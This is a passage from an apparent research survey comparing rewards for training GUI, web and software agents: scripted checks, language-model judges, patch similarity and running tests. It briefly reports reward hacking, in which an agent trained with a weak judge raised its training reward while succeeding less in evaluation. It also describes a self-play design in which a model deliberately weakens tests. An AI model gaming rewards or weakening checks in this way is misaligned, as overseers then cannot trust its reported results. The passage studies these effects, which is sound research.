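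The rest probably comes from repetition. After about 200 attempts at the same task on the same slides, an agent can learn where to click in that presentation, or which of two similar menus the task requires. This knowledge doesn't help with a presentation it has never seen. When a model improves on its training examples without improving equally on new ones, it is overfitting.

The script-trained agent's success rate fell from 43.0% on training tasks to 30.4% on held-out tasks. This drop is hard to interpret on its own, since tests allow more steps and remove the randomness. But the SeekJudge agents all did 9 to 15 points better on held-out tasks than on training tasks, so the test conditions or the test tasks must be easier, which makes the script-trained agent's drop more striking.

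Still, the script-trained agents' success on held-out tasks rose throughout training, though this is an average over both models and all three groups. They don't show the most damaging form of overfitting, in which success on new tasks falls as training continues. What they learned on the training tasks seems to have transferred slowly, and they might have caught up with a longer run or more tasks.

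It is less clear why SeekJudge's reward transferred better. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Its step scores reward general habits.** Reversing a mistake or noticing an error message is useful in any presentation, while the script for one task rewards only that task's result.
- **Its mistakes get in the way of memorising.** A judge that sometimes rejects a successful attempt, or accepts a failed one, gives the agent a less consistent push towards one exact solution. This would act as a kind of accidental regularisation, which is the general term for anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely.
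- **It brings in outside knowledge.** SeekJudge learned to recognise success from thousands of trajectories in other applications, so its reward reflects broader experience than 24 scripts do.

The experiment does not show whether the gap comes mainly from overfitting or from scripts rejecting valid solutions. If overfitting is the main cause, agents trained with scripts should close the gap as the number of training tasks grows. If the main cause is that the scripts reject valid solutions, more tasks of the same kind would not help. Nobody has tested the effect of adding training tasks on the same set-up.

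### Does the finer score explain the difference?

The main argument for how judges help was that a graded reward can rank failed attempts. The Impress runs test this by giving the agent less and less of SeekJudge's detail.

SeekJudge's more detailed scores can't explain all of its lead over the scripts. When it returned only pass or fail, as the scripts do, its agent still succeeded on 35.9% of held-out tasks, against 30.4% for the agent trained with scripts. That 5.5-point lead is about two-thirds of the full system's 8.4-point lead.

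Continuous scores without step scores reached 33.6%, slightly worse than pass or fail, with 8 fewer successes in 345 attempts. Repeated runs of the same arm vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so it is better to treat the two as equal than to conclude that a continuous score hurts. The result does not support the idea that a judge is useful because it ranks failures on a finer scale.

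Adding step scores to the continuous score raised held-out success from 33.6% to 38.8%, the largest difference between any two SeekJudge versions. Success on the training tasks also rose, from 24.3% to 30.1%. Step scores look useful even though the judge's step classes matched the human ones only about half the time. This may be because the errors partly cancel when the formula averages them over an attempt. However, these runs cover one starting model and one group of tasks, and step scores might matter less elsewhere.

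SeekJudge may also have had an unfair advantage, because the regression model that produces the trajectory score learned from human-checked labels, some of which came from the environment in which the agents trained. To test this, Wan and colleagues refitted the model without the labels from that environment and trained the agent again. The new agent reached 36.5% on held-out tasks, 2.3 points below the original SeekJudge run but 6 points above the agent trained with scripts, so most of the lead does not depend on those labels.

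All these percentages come from 23 tasks. Running the same tasks fifteen times reduces the noise from unlucky clicks and slow-loading windows, but it does not add new kinds of task. A gap of 8.4 points is about two tasks out of 23, and it could have been noticeably larger or smaller if Wan and colleagues had held out a different half of the Impress tasks. The operating-system results are even less certain because that group has only 12 test tasks, each worth more than 8 points.

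### Experiments that point the other way

A comparable experiment on Android phones favoured the programmatic reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GSAR*, used GRPO to train UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a close relative of the model that Wan and colleagues used, on 42 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks with rule-based checks. One agent learned from those checks and the other from a judge. The judge had unusually good information, since it received a screenshot of the finished task with the important elements marked, as well as the current screen and the list of actions.

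On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the untrained model solved 26.7%, the judge-trained agent 30.2% and the rule-trained agent 32.8%, which correspond to 31, 35 and 38 tasks. Both rewards helped, and the rule-trained agent solved three more tasks than the judge-trained agent.

This result and the SeekJudge result may conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues tested on the full benchmark, which includes the 42 training tasks, while Wan and colleagues tested only on tasks the agents had never seen. If programmatic rewards mostly help on the tasks an agent practises, as they did on Impress, then a test that mixes old and new tasks will favour them. Settling this would require the Android results for the held-out tasks alone. The judges also differ. The Android judge gives only a pass or fail, though a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge still beat the scripts on Impress.

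A judge can be faster than a programmatic check. Zhang and colleagues checked for success after every action, and the programmatic rules had to query the phone each time. Collecting the attempts for one training step took about 2,755 seconds with the rules and 2,342 seconds with the judge, even though the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model.

On the desktop, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, provide the baseline that Wan and colleagues' results lack. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same starting model as Wan and colleagues, on OSWorld tasks from Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. Training on script rewards alone raised the share of tasks solved from 22.6% to 30.4%, averaged over three runs.

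They also trained an agent whose reward kept the scripts and added SeekJudge's step scores. It solved 31.4%, one point more. Because the reward is a hybrid, this result cannot show what happens when a judge replaces the scripts, but it suggests that SeekJudge's step scores help less when the scripts already supply the outcome. On Impress, where step scores had helped Wan and colleagues' agent most clearly, the agent trained on the hybrid reward solved 41.1%, compared with 41.6% for the one trained on the scripts alone.

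These results also show how unreliable a single run is. Shang and colleagues report both a single-run figure and a three-run mean for each agent, and the single-run figure was always higher. For the script-trained agent, the single run was 35.7% and the mean was 30.4%. That difference is about as large as SeekJudge's lead over the scripts with UI-TARS.

Of these experiments, the one with the most tasks did not train an agent on script rewards. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks, then tested it on those tasks and on 74 held-out tasks that require several applications. They compared rewards from three judges. The first was ZeroGUI, an existing judge that reads only the recorded screenshots. The other two were versions of VeriCUA, which can also open the application after the agent has finished and look for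 missing evidence. One version used an off-the-shelf model, and the other used the same model after it was trained to decide what to check.

They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in four attempts, which gives higher numbers than a plain success rate:

| Reward used in training | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 123 solved | 13 solved |
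| ZeroGUI | 127 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, off-the-shelf model | 128 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, trained model | 132 | 17 |

Every judge helped a little, and the trained VeriCUA helped most, including on combinations of applications the agent had not practised. But the largest gain was 9 tasks out of 280. Because the agent, tasks and budget were held fixed, the comparison is good evidence about which judge is better. It doesn't show whether training with rewards from OSWorld's scripts would have helped more. Wang and colleagues had those scripts, since they used them to train the judge and score the agents.

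## What do experiments on web and mobile agents add?

Researchers usually train web agents on rewards from judges because it is hard to write a script that checks work on a live website. Most of their experiments don't include programmatic rewards for comparison, so they show more about which judge trains better agents than about whether a judge can replace a script.

### Why live websites favour judges

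OSWorld's scripts can check whether an agent completed its task because researchers control the whole computer. On a live shopping site, prices and stock change, and researchers can't look inside the shop's database. Many goals also have no single right answer. If a user asks for a good waterproof jacket under $100, dozens of products might qualify.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-ended web tasks often lack reliable rule-based checks, and Kar and colleagues give the same reason for using a GPT-4o judge in Weblica. Live sites also block agents. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 28 websites, including Reddit, FedEx and Best Buy, because of human-verification checks, refused access or faults. Yang, Wu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent and traced 51 to access or environment problems, which a better reward would not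 fix.

Researchers who want programmatic rewards therefore tend to train on websites they run themselves. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on such sites, using only a pass-or-fail reward for task success. In Yang and colleagues' list of earlier systems, every one that trained on the live web used a judge, while nearly all of those trained on simulated or self-hosted sites used rules. Because the reward and the environment change together, comparing published success rates across these systems can't isolate the effect of the reward.

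### A judge against a rule that copies past actions

He and colleagues compare a judge with a programmatic rule on live websites, and the judge does better. But their rule checks whether the agent's next action matches one that worked before, not whether the agent completed the task.

Training alternates between two stages, for ten rounds:

1. The agent attempts 256 tasks on live sites, with at most 20 steps each. The researchers save the states it passes through, each consisting of the instruction, the past actions and the current screenshot.
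2. For each saved state, the agent proposes several possible next actions. The reward scores each proposal, and GRPO compares the proposals with one another. The browser never carries them out.

In the rule arm, the researchers keep only states from successful attempts and use the agent's action in each state as the reference. A proposed action earns 0.1 for a valid format and another 0.9 if it matches the reference. To match, it must be the same type of action, any typed text must overlap enough with the reference text, and any click must land on the same element. In the judge arm, a language model receives the instruction, the past actions and a screenshot with the proposed action's target marked, and judges whether the action is correct.

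Suppose a successful attempt clicked the Search button. From the same state, the agent makes four proposals, two that click the button and two that press Enter. The rule gives each click a reward of 1 and each Enter press 0.1, so GRPO gives the clicks an advantage of +1 and the Enter presses −1. The agent learns to avoid Enter even though it would have worked, and patch similarity has the same fault.

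He and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL and had GPT-5 decide which attempts succeeded on three web benchmarks. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Starting model | Reward | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B | Reference rule | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B | Judge | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B | Untrained | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
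| 8B | Reference rule | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B | Judge | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

The judge-trained agent scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. The exception was the smaller agent on Online-Mind2Web, which scored about a point higher when trained with the rule.

However, the judge-trained agent also had more training data, because the judge can score proposals from failed attempts, while the rule has no reference action for them. He and colleagues therefore ran a comparison on WebVoyager with the 4B model in which every agent trained on the same states from successful attempts. The rule-trained agent reached 34.7%, and agents trained by two different judges reached 36.6% and 36.8%. The judge's lead fell from 7.7 points to about 2, so roughly three-quarters of it came from the extra states. The remaining gap is about the same size as the standard deviation that Wan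 and colleagues measured between repeated runs on desktop tasks.

Learning from failed attempts is an advantage over matching reference actions. But a script that checks the final result can also score failed attempts, so PRO-CUA can't show how a judge compares with scripts like OSWorld's.

The outcome measure is another weak point, because GPT-5 might give higher scores to habits that a language-model judge taught the agent. But an agent trained with Qwen3-VL-4B as the judge did as well under GPT-5's grading as one trained with GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5 didn't seem to favour its own model family. Qwen3-VL-4B was also less strict, accepting over 70% of proposals while GPT-5-mini accepted about half. He and colleagues suggest that this difference mattered little because GRPO only compares proposals made from the same state.

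### Judges compared with other judges on the live web

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 412 successful demonstrations, then trained it with GRPO on about 2,200 live-web tasks. GPT-4.1 judged each finished attempt a success or failure based on the instruction, the agent's answer, the action history and three recent screenshots. The researchers call this reward a hybrid, but its programmatic part only checks that the agent's responses have the right format and that the attempt finished, so the judge alone decides whether the task succeeded.

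The model's average success rate across WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and the shopping benchmark DeepShop rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after training on the demonstrations, and to 68.4% after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 had also selected the demonstrations, so its judgements influenced the agent before reinforcement learning began.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain a 16-point gain from reinforcement learning, but other language models judged the outcomes on all three benchmarks. The WebVoyager result deserves the most caution because its standard GPT-4o judge often accepted invented claims when Xue and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's.

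A training run with GPT-4.1 as the judge needed 43,200 calls to the model and cost about $545. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. The agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3%, almost the same as the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop.

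Another experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B, without special training, as the judge. The agent earned higher training rewards under this judge but succeeded much less often in evaluation, a clear case of reward hacking. Researchers who tested only this judge could have concluded that judged rewards don't work on the web.

The training method also affects an agent's success rate, so the size of a gain doesn't show how good the reward was. *WebGym* (2026) introduces a large collection of live-web tasks and reports that training raised an agent's success rate on its test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. Its method trains the model to imitate only successful attempts. When Yang and colleagues tried a similar method with their own agent and tasks, the success rate fell below 30%, while GRPO raised it above 50%.

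### Judges on Android phones

The phone experiments have a better outcome measure, because AndroidWorld's rules decide whether each task succeeded. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 96 phone tasks written by a larger model. Each arm used GRPO with four attempts per task, and only the judge changed. Among the judges, SEAgent is a model trained specifically as a critic, and ZeroGUI and OS-Themis are the ones from the desktop experiments. OS-Themis checks milestones and has a reviewer look for missed failures before it gives a verdict.

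| Reward used in training | Qwen3-VL-4B on AndroidWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, 235B judge | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B judge | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B judge | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Every judge improved both agents, and OS-Themis improved them most. OS-Themis's best gains on AndroidWorld, 6 and 7 percentage points, amount to seven or eight of the 116 tasks. Smaller gaps are less reliable. For example, SEAgent did better than ZeroGUI with the smaller agent but worse with the larger one.

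More training tasks helped further. In a separate run, Li and colleagues trained the 4B agent on 1,024 tasks with the 235B version of OS-Themis, and the agent reached 55.6%.

A judge's accuracy doesn't fully predict how well agents trained with it perform. On Li and colleagues' benchmark of 1,409 attempts, the 235B ZeroGUI judge and the 8B OS-Themis judge had almost the same accuracy, 79.6% and 79.3%. Yet agents trained with the 8B OS-Themis judge scored 4.8 points higher with the smaller starting model and 1.7 points higher with the larger one. The 235B OS-Themis judge was more accurate, at 88.0%, but its agents scored only about a point higher than those trained with the 8B version.

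Li and colleagues used a rule-based evaluator to monitor progress on 64 validation tasks, but unlike Zhang and colleagues in *GSAR*, they didn't train an agent on its verdicts. Their gains over the untrained model therefore don't show that OS-Themis can match rule-based rewards. In Wan and colleagues' desktop experiment, agents trained with OS-Themis did slightly worse than those trained with scripts.

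### Two more judge-only experiments on the desktop

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge called VAGEN that can gather evidence beyond the recorded screenshots. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it opens earlier screenshots, and if those aren't enough either, it can run commands or use the computer itself. To check whether an agent bought a book, for example, it can open the shop's order page.

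Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and tested it on OSWorld-Verified. The model solved 22.4% of the tasks before this training and 34.3% after training with VAGEN, a judge that inspects the computer. The next-best judge, ProRe, also inspects the computer, and training with it raised the score to 30.5%. Judges that saw little more than the final screenshot and the agent's actions helped less.

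The agents didn't train on the test tasks, so memorising them can't explain the gain. The scripts that counted successes also seem to err mostly by being too strict. When Cui and colleagues audited attempts by test agents, they found no failed attempts that the scripts had counted as successes. But in attempts by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, two annotators agreed on 34 successes that the scripts had rejected. One agent had correctly identified a mountain in a photo and saved it as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only other versions of the name.

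VAGEN's 34.3% is higher than the 30.4% that Shang and colleagues reached by training the same starting model on script rewards. The two agents trained on different tasks, though, so the gap doesn't show that VAGEN is the better reward.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct a judge's mistakes mathematically. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. Using labelled attempts, they estimate how often it rejects successes and accepts failures, then adjust its verdict, which is 1 or 0:

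corrected reward = (verdict − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose the judge rejects 30% of successes and accepts 10% of failures. An accepted attempt gets a reward of (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about −0.17. A real success then earns an average of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, and a real failure earns an average of 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

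They trained UI-TARS with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. These are the results for agents that each specialised in one operating system:

| Reward used in training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
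| Corrected verdict | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 points on average but only 1.4 on OSWorld, where the raw verdict had already produced most of the gain. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but their results table shows a 13.5-point increase.

The corrected reward may have worked better for reasons other than removing bias. With fixed error rates, every accepted attempt gets one value and every rejected attempt gets a lower one, so the correction never changes how attempts rank. It would make no difference under GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. In PPO, the change in scale can affect training, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge. The correction also doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong, so the agent still earns a high reward whenever the judge mistakes a failure for a success.

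### WebArena has both kinds of reward

WebArena suits comparisons of programmatic and judged rewards on the web because researchers host its sites themselves and its tasks come with checks. WebArena-Lite, a smaller version, has 165 tasks on shopping, shopping-administration, Reddit, GitLab and map sites. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reset the sites before each evaluation, which would not have been possible on the live web.

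Although WebArena has its own checks, WebRL (2024), one of the best-known early systems, trained agents there on rewards from a judge, a learned outcome model. *AutoGLM* (2024) describes generating harder or easier practice tasks by rewriting the instructions of tasks the agent had failed, then filtering them with a critic model before the next round of training. WebArena's checks were written for its original tasks, so a learned judge is a practical way to score the new ones.

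*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this design. It trains with a growing set of tasks and uses an outcome model that reads the user's request, the action history and the final page, then answers YES or NO.

Cui and colleagues built a WebRL-style judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on UI-TARS's attempts at desktop tasks. The judge accepted only 56.2% of the attempts that people had counted as successes, and 76.6% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. These figures don't measure the accuracy of WebRL's own model, which was trained to judge web tasks.

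*AutoWebGLM* (2024), an early web-agent system, treated rewards from the environment and rewards from a reward model as interchangeable. WebRL later used one kind and WebAgent-R1 the other, both on self-hosted sites, but their training methods also differed, so their results can't show which reward is better.

A fair comparison on WebArena would train one copy of an agent on the benchmark's programmatic checks and another on a language-model judge, using only tasks that have checks. People would also need to grade the final attempts, because the checks undercounted the successes of Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o agent by a margin larger than most of the differences between rewards in these experiments.

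## For software agents, how does rewarding patch similarity compare with running the tests?

No published experiment appears to have trained two copies of the same software agent, one rewarded for patch similarity and the other for passing tests. The closest comparisons either leave out one of the two rewards or use short programs instead of repositories. They suggest that rewarding patch similarity improves a model by a few points, and that tests are probably the better reward where there is a working environment to run them.

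### How SWE-RL scores a patch

SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta released in early 2025, was an early open method for applying reinforcement learning to repository issues. The model receives an issue and the relevant code, and writes an edit. If a program can't read the output as a valid edit, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is the patch similarity, a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ (characters in the model's change + characters in the developers' change)

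The penalty makes malformed output score lower than even a useless edit, which scores at least 0. If seven of eight attempts score 0.3 and the eighth is malformed, GRPO gives the malformed attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, which strongly pushes the model to learn the format early.

Running tests, unlike computing patch similarity, requires a container in which an old version of the project still builds, with the right versions of its dependencies. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this requirement reduces the available data. SWE-Gym, a collection of repository issues, has 66,894 tasks in its raw form, without environments, and 2,438 in its executable form.

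The leap-day issue shows what the score misses. Suppose the developers fixed the parser by correcting the line that decides whether a year is a leap year, and two attempts changed the same line:

| Change | New line | Accepts 29 February 2024? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fix | `leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | Yes | 1 |
| Attempt A | `leap = year % 4 != 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | No | 0.98 |
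| Attempt B | `leap = calendar.isleap(year)` | Yes | 0.34 |

Attempt A differs from the reference by one character, so 60 of its 61 characters match. It also turns the rule upside down, so the parser now rejects 29 February in 2024 and accepts it in 2023. Attempt B calls a function in Python's standard library that applies exactly the developers' rule, but only about 15 characters match, out of 61 in one line and 28 in the other. (A real score covers the whole change, so the figures would differ somewhat.)

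Patch A may be closer to the reference patch than patch B, yet fail the tests that B passes. If four attempts in a group of eight look like A and four look like B, rewarding similarity makes GRPO give every A an advantage of +1 and every B an advantage of −1. With tests as the reward, the signs are reversed.

Cases this bad are presumably uncommon, since models improve when they train on the similarity score. A patch that changes the right lines in roughly the right way is more likely to be correct than one that edits the wrong file. SWE-RL also tested a reward given only for an exact match with the reference patch, and the graded score trained a better model. Exact matches are so rare that, under the exact-match reward, all eight attempts in most groups score zero.

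### What patch similarity has achieved

SWE-RL's model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A fixed pipeline calls the model once to find the files that need changing and again to write the edit. The model doesn't explore the repository or run commands in between, so it isn't an agent in the sense of choosing its own steps.

The 41.0% is also the best of 500 attempts, chosen with the help of tests, according to Jain and colleagues, and not the success rate of a single attempt. SWE-RL's headline result therefore depended on running many tests, even though its training used none.

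The cleanest experiment on patch similarity compares it with a judge. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair code, also in a pipeline, and based the reward on either text similarity, as in SWE-RL, or a judge's assessment. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter coding model, read the model's patch and the developers' patch and answered whether they were similar in meaning. The reward was the probability it gave to "yes". A judge like this could recognise Attempt B as equivalent to the reference.

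They also tried setting every score below 0.5 to zero, in case low scores were mostly noise. These are the single-attempt resolve rates, averaged over four runs:

| Reward used in training | Given the right files | Given files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge's similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
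| Judge's similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Both rewards helped, and the judge beat text similarity by at most 1.1 points, or five or six issues in 500. Because both rewards are graded and everything else stayed fixed, the comparison isolates the effect of the reward's source unusually well. Using a much more expensive judge to compare patches with the same reference seems to add little. Setting low scores to zero helped text similarity slightly and made no difference for the judge, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that text similarity stops being informative once two patches look different. It would not have helped Attempt B, whose score of 0.34 would become zero.

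They had no arm that trained on test results.

### Training on test results

DeepSWE, from 2025, is a well-documented early example of rewarding an agent by running the tests. According to Together AI, the developers trained Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, with reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, using 64 H100 processors for six days. Unlike SWE-RL's model, DeepSWE searches the repository, edits files, runs shell commands and checks its own work before submitting a patch.

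R2E-Gym supplies the executable environments this needs. Jain and colleagues built its tasks from ordinary commits in Python projects, without waiting for someone to file an issue:

1. They pick a commit that makes an interesting change and rebuild the project as it stood at the time.
2. They look for fail-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. If the commit has none, a model writes some.
3. A language model then writes the issue text, with the failing tests in view so that the description is specific.

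Synthetic issues seem to work about as well as real ones for training. Models trained by imitation on 400 trajectories from real issues resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.8% for models trained on 400 trajectories from synthetic issues.

DeepSWE resolved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts. According to its Hugging Face model card, *DeepSWE Preview*, 200 training steps produced a gain of about 20 points. The card's headline figure of 59.0% comes from choosing among several attempts at each issue.

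That was a leading open result in mid-2025, but it has since been surpassed. Code World Model, a Meta model of the same size, reached 53.9% in single attempts a few months later. AlphaNeural's *OpenSWE*, a copy of another model's card, reports 62.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained only by imitating successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. The benchmark is also starting to be replaced. Cognition evaluated its new model on SWE-Bench Pro because OpenAI recommends it as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*.

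In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a pass-or-fail reward for passing all the tests as a standard recipe for software agents. Shum and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained on test results. In *CodeMidas*, Ye and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 5,545 tasks, using only pass-or-fail test results as the reward, and it improved on all five outside benchmarks. On one of them, a 2026 benchmark also named DeepSWE, the model's score rose from 10.0% to 21.7%.

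Rewarding an agent for the share of tests passed gives failed patches different rewards, but that share can be misleading. Suppose a date parser has 40 old tests and one new leap-day test. Leaving the code untouched passes 40 of 41, or 98%. A patch that fixes leap days but breaks two old tests passes 39, so the agent gets a higher reward for doing nothing.

CodeLift, a method by Xu and colleagues, corrects for this during training. It groups tests that reject the same patches, so 40 easy tests that every patch passes count as one group, and gives more weight to groups that few patches pass. The tests can then provide a graded reward without a reference patch or a judge.

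### Using both rewards on one agent

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on Code World Model, describes a reward that uses patch similarity only when a hidden test fails. If all the hidden tests pass, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the reward is 0 if SWE-RL's similarity score is above 0.5 and −1 if it is not. The agent chooses its own actions, using a shell and an editor for up to 128 turns.

This ordering removes the worst failure in the leap-day example, because Attempt B earns 1 and Attempt A earns 0. It also gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails. Suppose three of eight failed patches resemble the reference. The rewards are three 0s and five −1s, with a mean of −0.625. Code World Model's version of GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ignoring an adjustment for attempt length, the three similar patches get +0.625 and the other five get −0.375.

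Such groups were a problem in this training set because the starting model had failed every one of at least 32 attempts on 5,700 of the 12,600 issues. The researchers also showed the agent the hidden tests as a hint early in training, which raised the success rate on those issues from zero to about 30%.

They write that adding similarity to tests helped in an early ablation, meaning a run with that one part removed, because it taught the agent to find the faulty code more precisely, but they give no numbers. This is the closest anyone has come to the missing comparison, though it did not include an agent trained on similarity alone.

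Some of SWE-RL's developers have since stopped using patch similarity as a reward. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one model in two roles. In the first, it breaks a working repository and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the fault. In the second, it sees the tests that were removed or weakened and has to repair the code. The repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if any fail.

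In Wei and colleagues' self-play experiment, the original code is always available as a reference patch, so a similarity reward would have taken very little work to add, but they left it out. This is some evidence of what experienced researchers choose, though they didn't test the alternative. Their experiment compares self-made tasks with tasks based on human-written issues, and both arms train on test results. Self-play gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and stayed ahead of the human-data arm throughout.

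### A controlled comparison on short programs

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, trained the same models on two rewards, but the task was to write a single function or class in one reply, with no repository or tools. They had a language model write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 programming questions, then discarded tests that a stronger model's solution failed. That left about 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

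One arm received 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The other received a score from a learned reward model, which never ran the program. That model had learned from about 300,000 pairs of programs, in each of which one program had passed far more of the tests. These are the average scores over nine benchmark results, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before training | Learned reward | Test reward |
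|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

With the two instruction-tuned models, the two rewards led to scores within a point of each other. With the base model, which had the most room to improve, the test reward led to a score 3.2 points higher. On the main completion version of BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark that uses real software libraries, the learned reward lowered the base model's score from 45.8% to 41.9%, while the test reward raised it to 48.6%.

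Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking but did not measure it. Alternatively, the reward model may have scored the base model's programs unreliably because they were too unlike the instruction-tuned coder's programs it had learned from. The reward model was trained to imitate test results, and the real tests did as well or better in two of three cases. Repository agents may behave differently because their attempts are much longer.

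### Why the published resolve rates can't settle it

It is tempting to line up the systems and read off the better reward:

| System | Reward | How it works | Single attempt | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL, 70B | Patch similarity | Pipeline | | 41.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade, 14B | Judge's similarity | Pipeline | 43.1% | 53.8% |
| DeepSWE, 32B | Tests | Free agent | 42.2% | 59.0% |
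| Code World Model, 32B | Tests, then similarity | Free agent | 53.9% | 65.8% |
| R2E-Gym's own model, 32B | None (imitation) | Free agent | 34.4% | 51.0% |

Choosing among several attempts adds 11 to 17 points to the single-attempt score in every row that has both scores. That is several times the effect of any reward in the controlled comparisons above, so readers can't learn anything about training by comparing a best-of-500 score with a single-attempt score.

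Single-attempt scores are no better for comparing the two rewards. Nemotron-Cascade scores slightly higher than DeepSWE with less than half the parameters, but this isn't clear evidence for similarity rewards. It already resolved 39.6% of issues before its reinforcement learning on software issues began, because it had learned from a much larger model's answers and from other kinds of reinforcement learning. Training on software issues then added 3.5 points, while DeepSWE gained about 20 from a general-purpose starting point. Those gains aren't comparable either, because a model that starts low can make easy improvements, such as learning to use the tools without format errors. Code World Model reports that imitation data alone took its model from resolving hardly any issues to resolving 43%, before the final round of reinforcement learning.

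The scaffold, the software that connects a model to the repository, also affects how much work patch similarity saves. In a pipeline, researchers who reward similarity don't have to build environments at all. An agent that runs commands needs a working container anyway, so similarity saves only the work of finding or writing tests.

Several laboratories could afford to run a decisive experiment. They would start with one open model that has had no reinforcement learning, such as the checkpoint Wei and colleagues started from, and train copies of it as agents that choose their own steps. All the copies would train on the same R2E-Gym tasks, which have both reference patches and tests. One copy would be rewarded for passing the tests, one for graded similarity to the reference patch, one for similarity above a pass-or-fail cutoff, and one with Code World Model's combination. The copy with the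 cutoff would help show whether a difference between the test and graded-similarity rewards comes from what is measured or from how finely it is scored.

Each arm needs several training runs. A resolve rate near 40% on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2 points from the sample of issues alone, and variation between training runs adds to it. Agents should be scored on single attempts at issues in repositories they never trained on, and people should check a sample of the test verdicts in case the tests' errors favour the arm trained with test rewards.

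Researchers should also record what share of the similarity-trained agent's patches score above 0.9 but fail the tests. If that share grows during training, the agent is learning to write patches that look like the developers' work without fixing the bug.

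## Can a learned verifier replace the tests?

To train an agent on test results, researchers need tests for every issue. A learned verifier scores attempts without tests, so it could make many more repository issues usable for training. In the one experiment that trained one copy of a software agent on a verifier's scores and another on test results, the two did about equally well. An agent trained on both rewards did better than either.

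The verifier in that experiment was trained on attempts labelled by real tests, so the experiment shows only whether researchers could stop using tests once they had trained it.

### Four rewards for one agent

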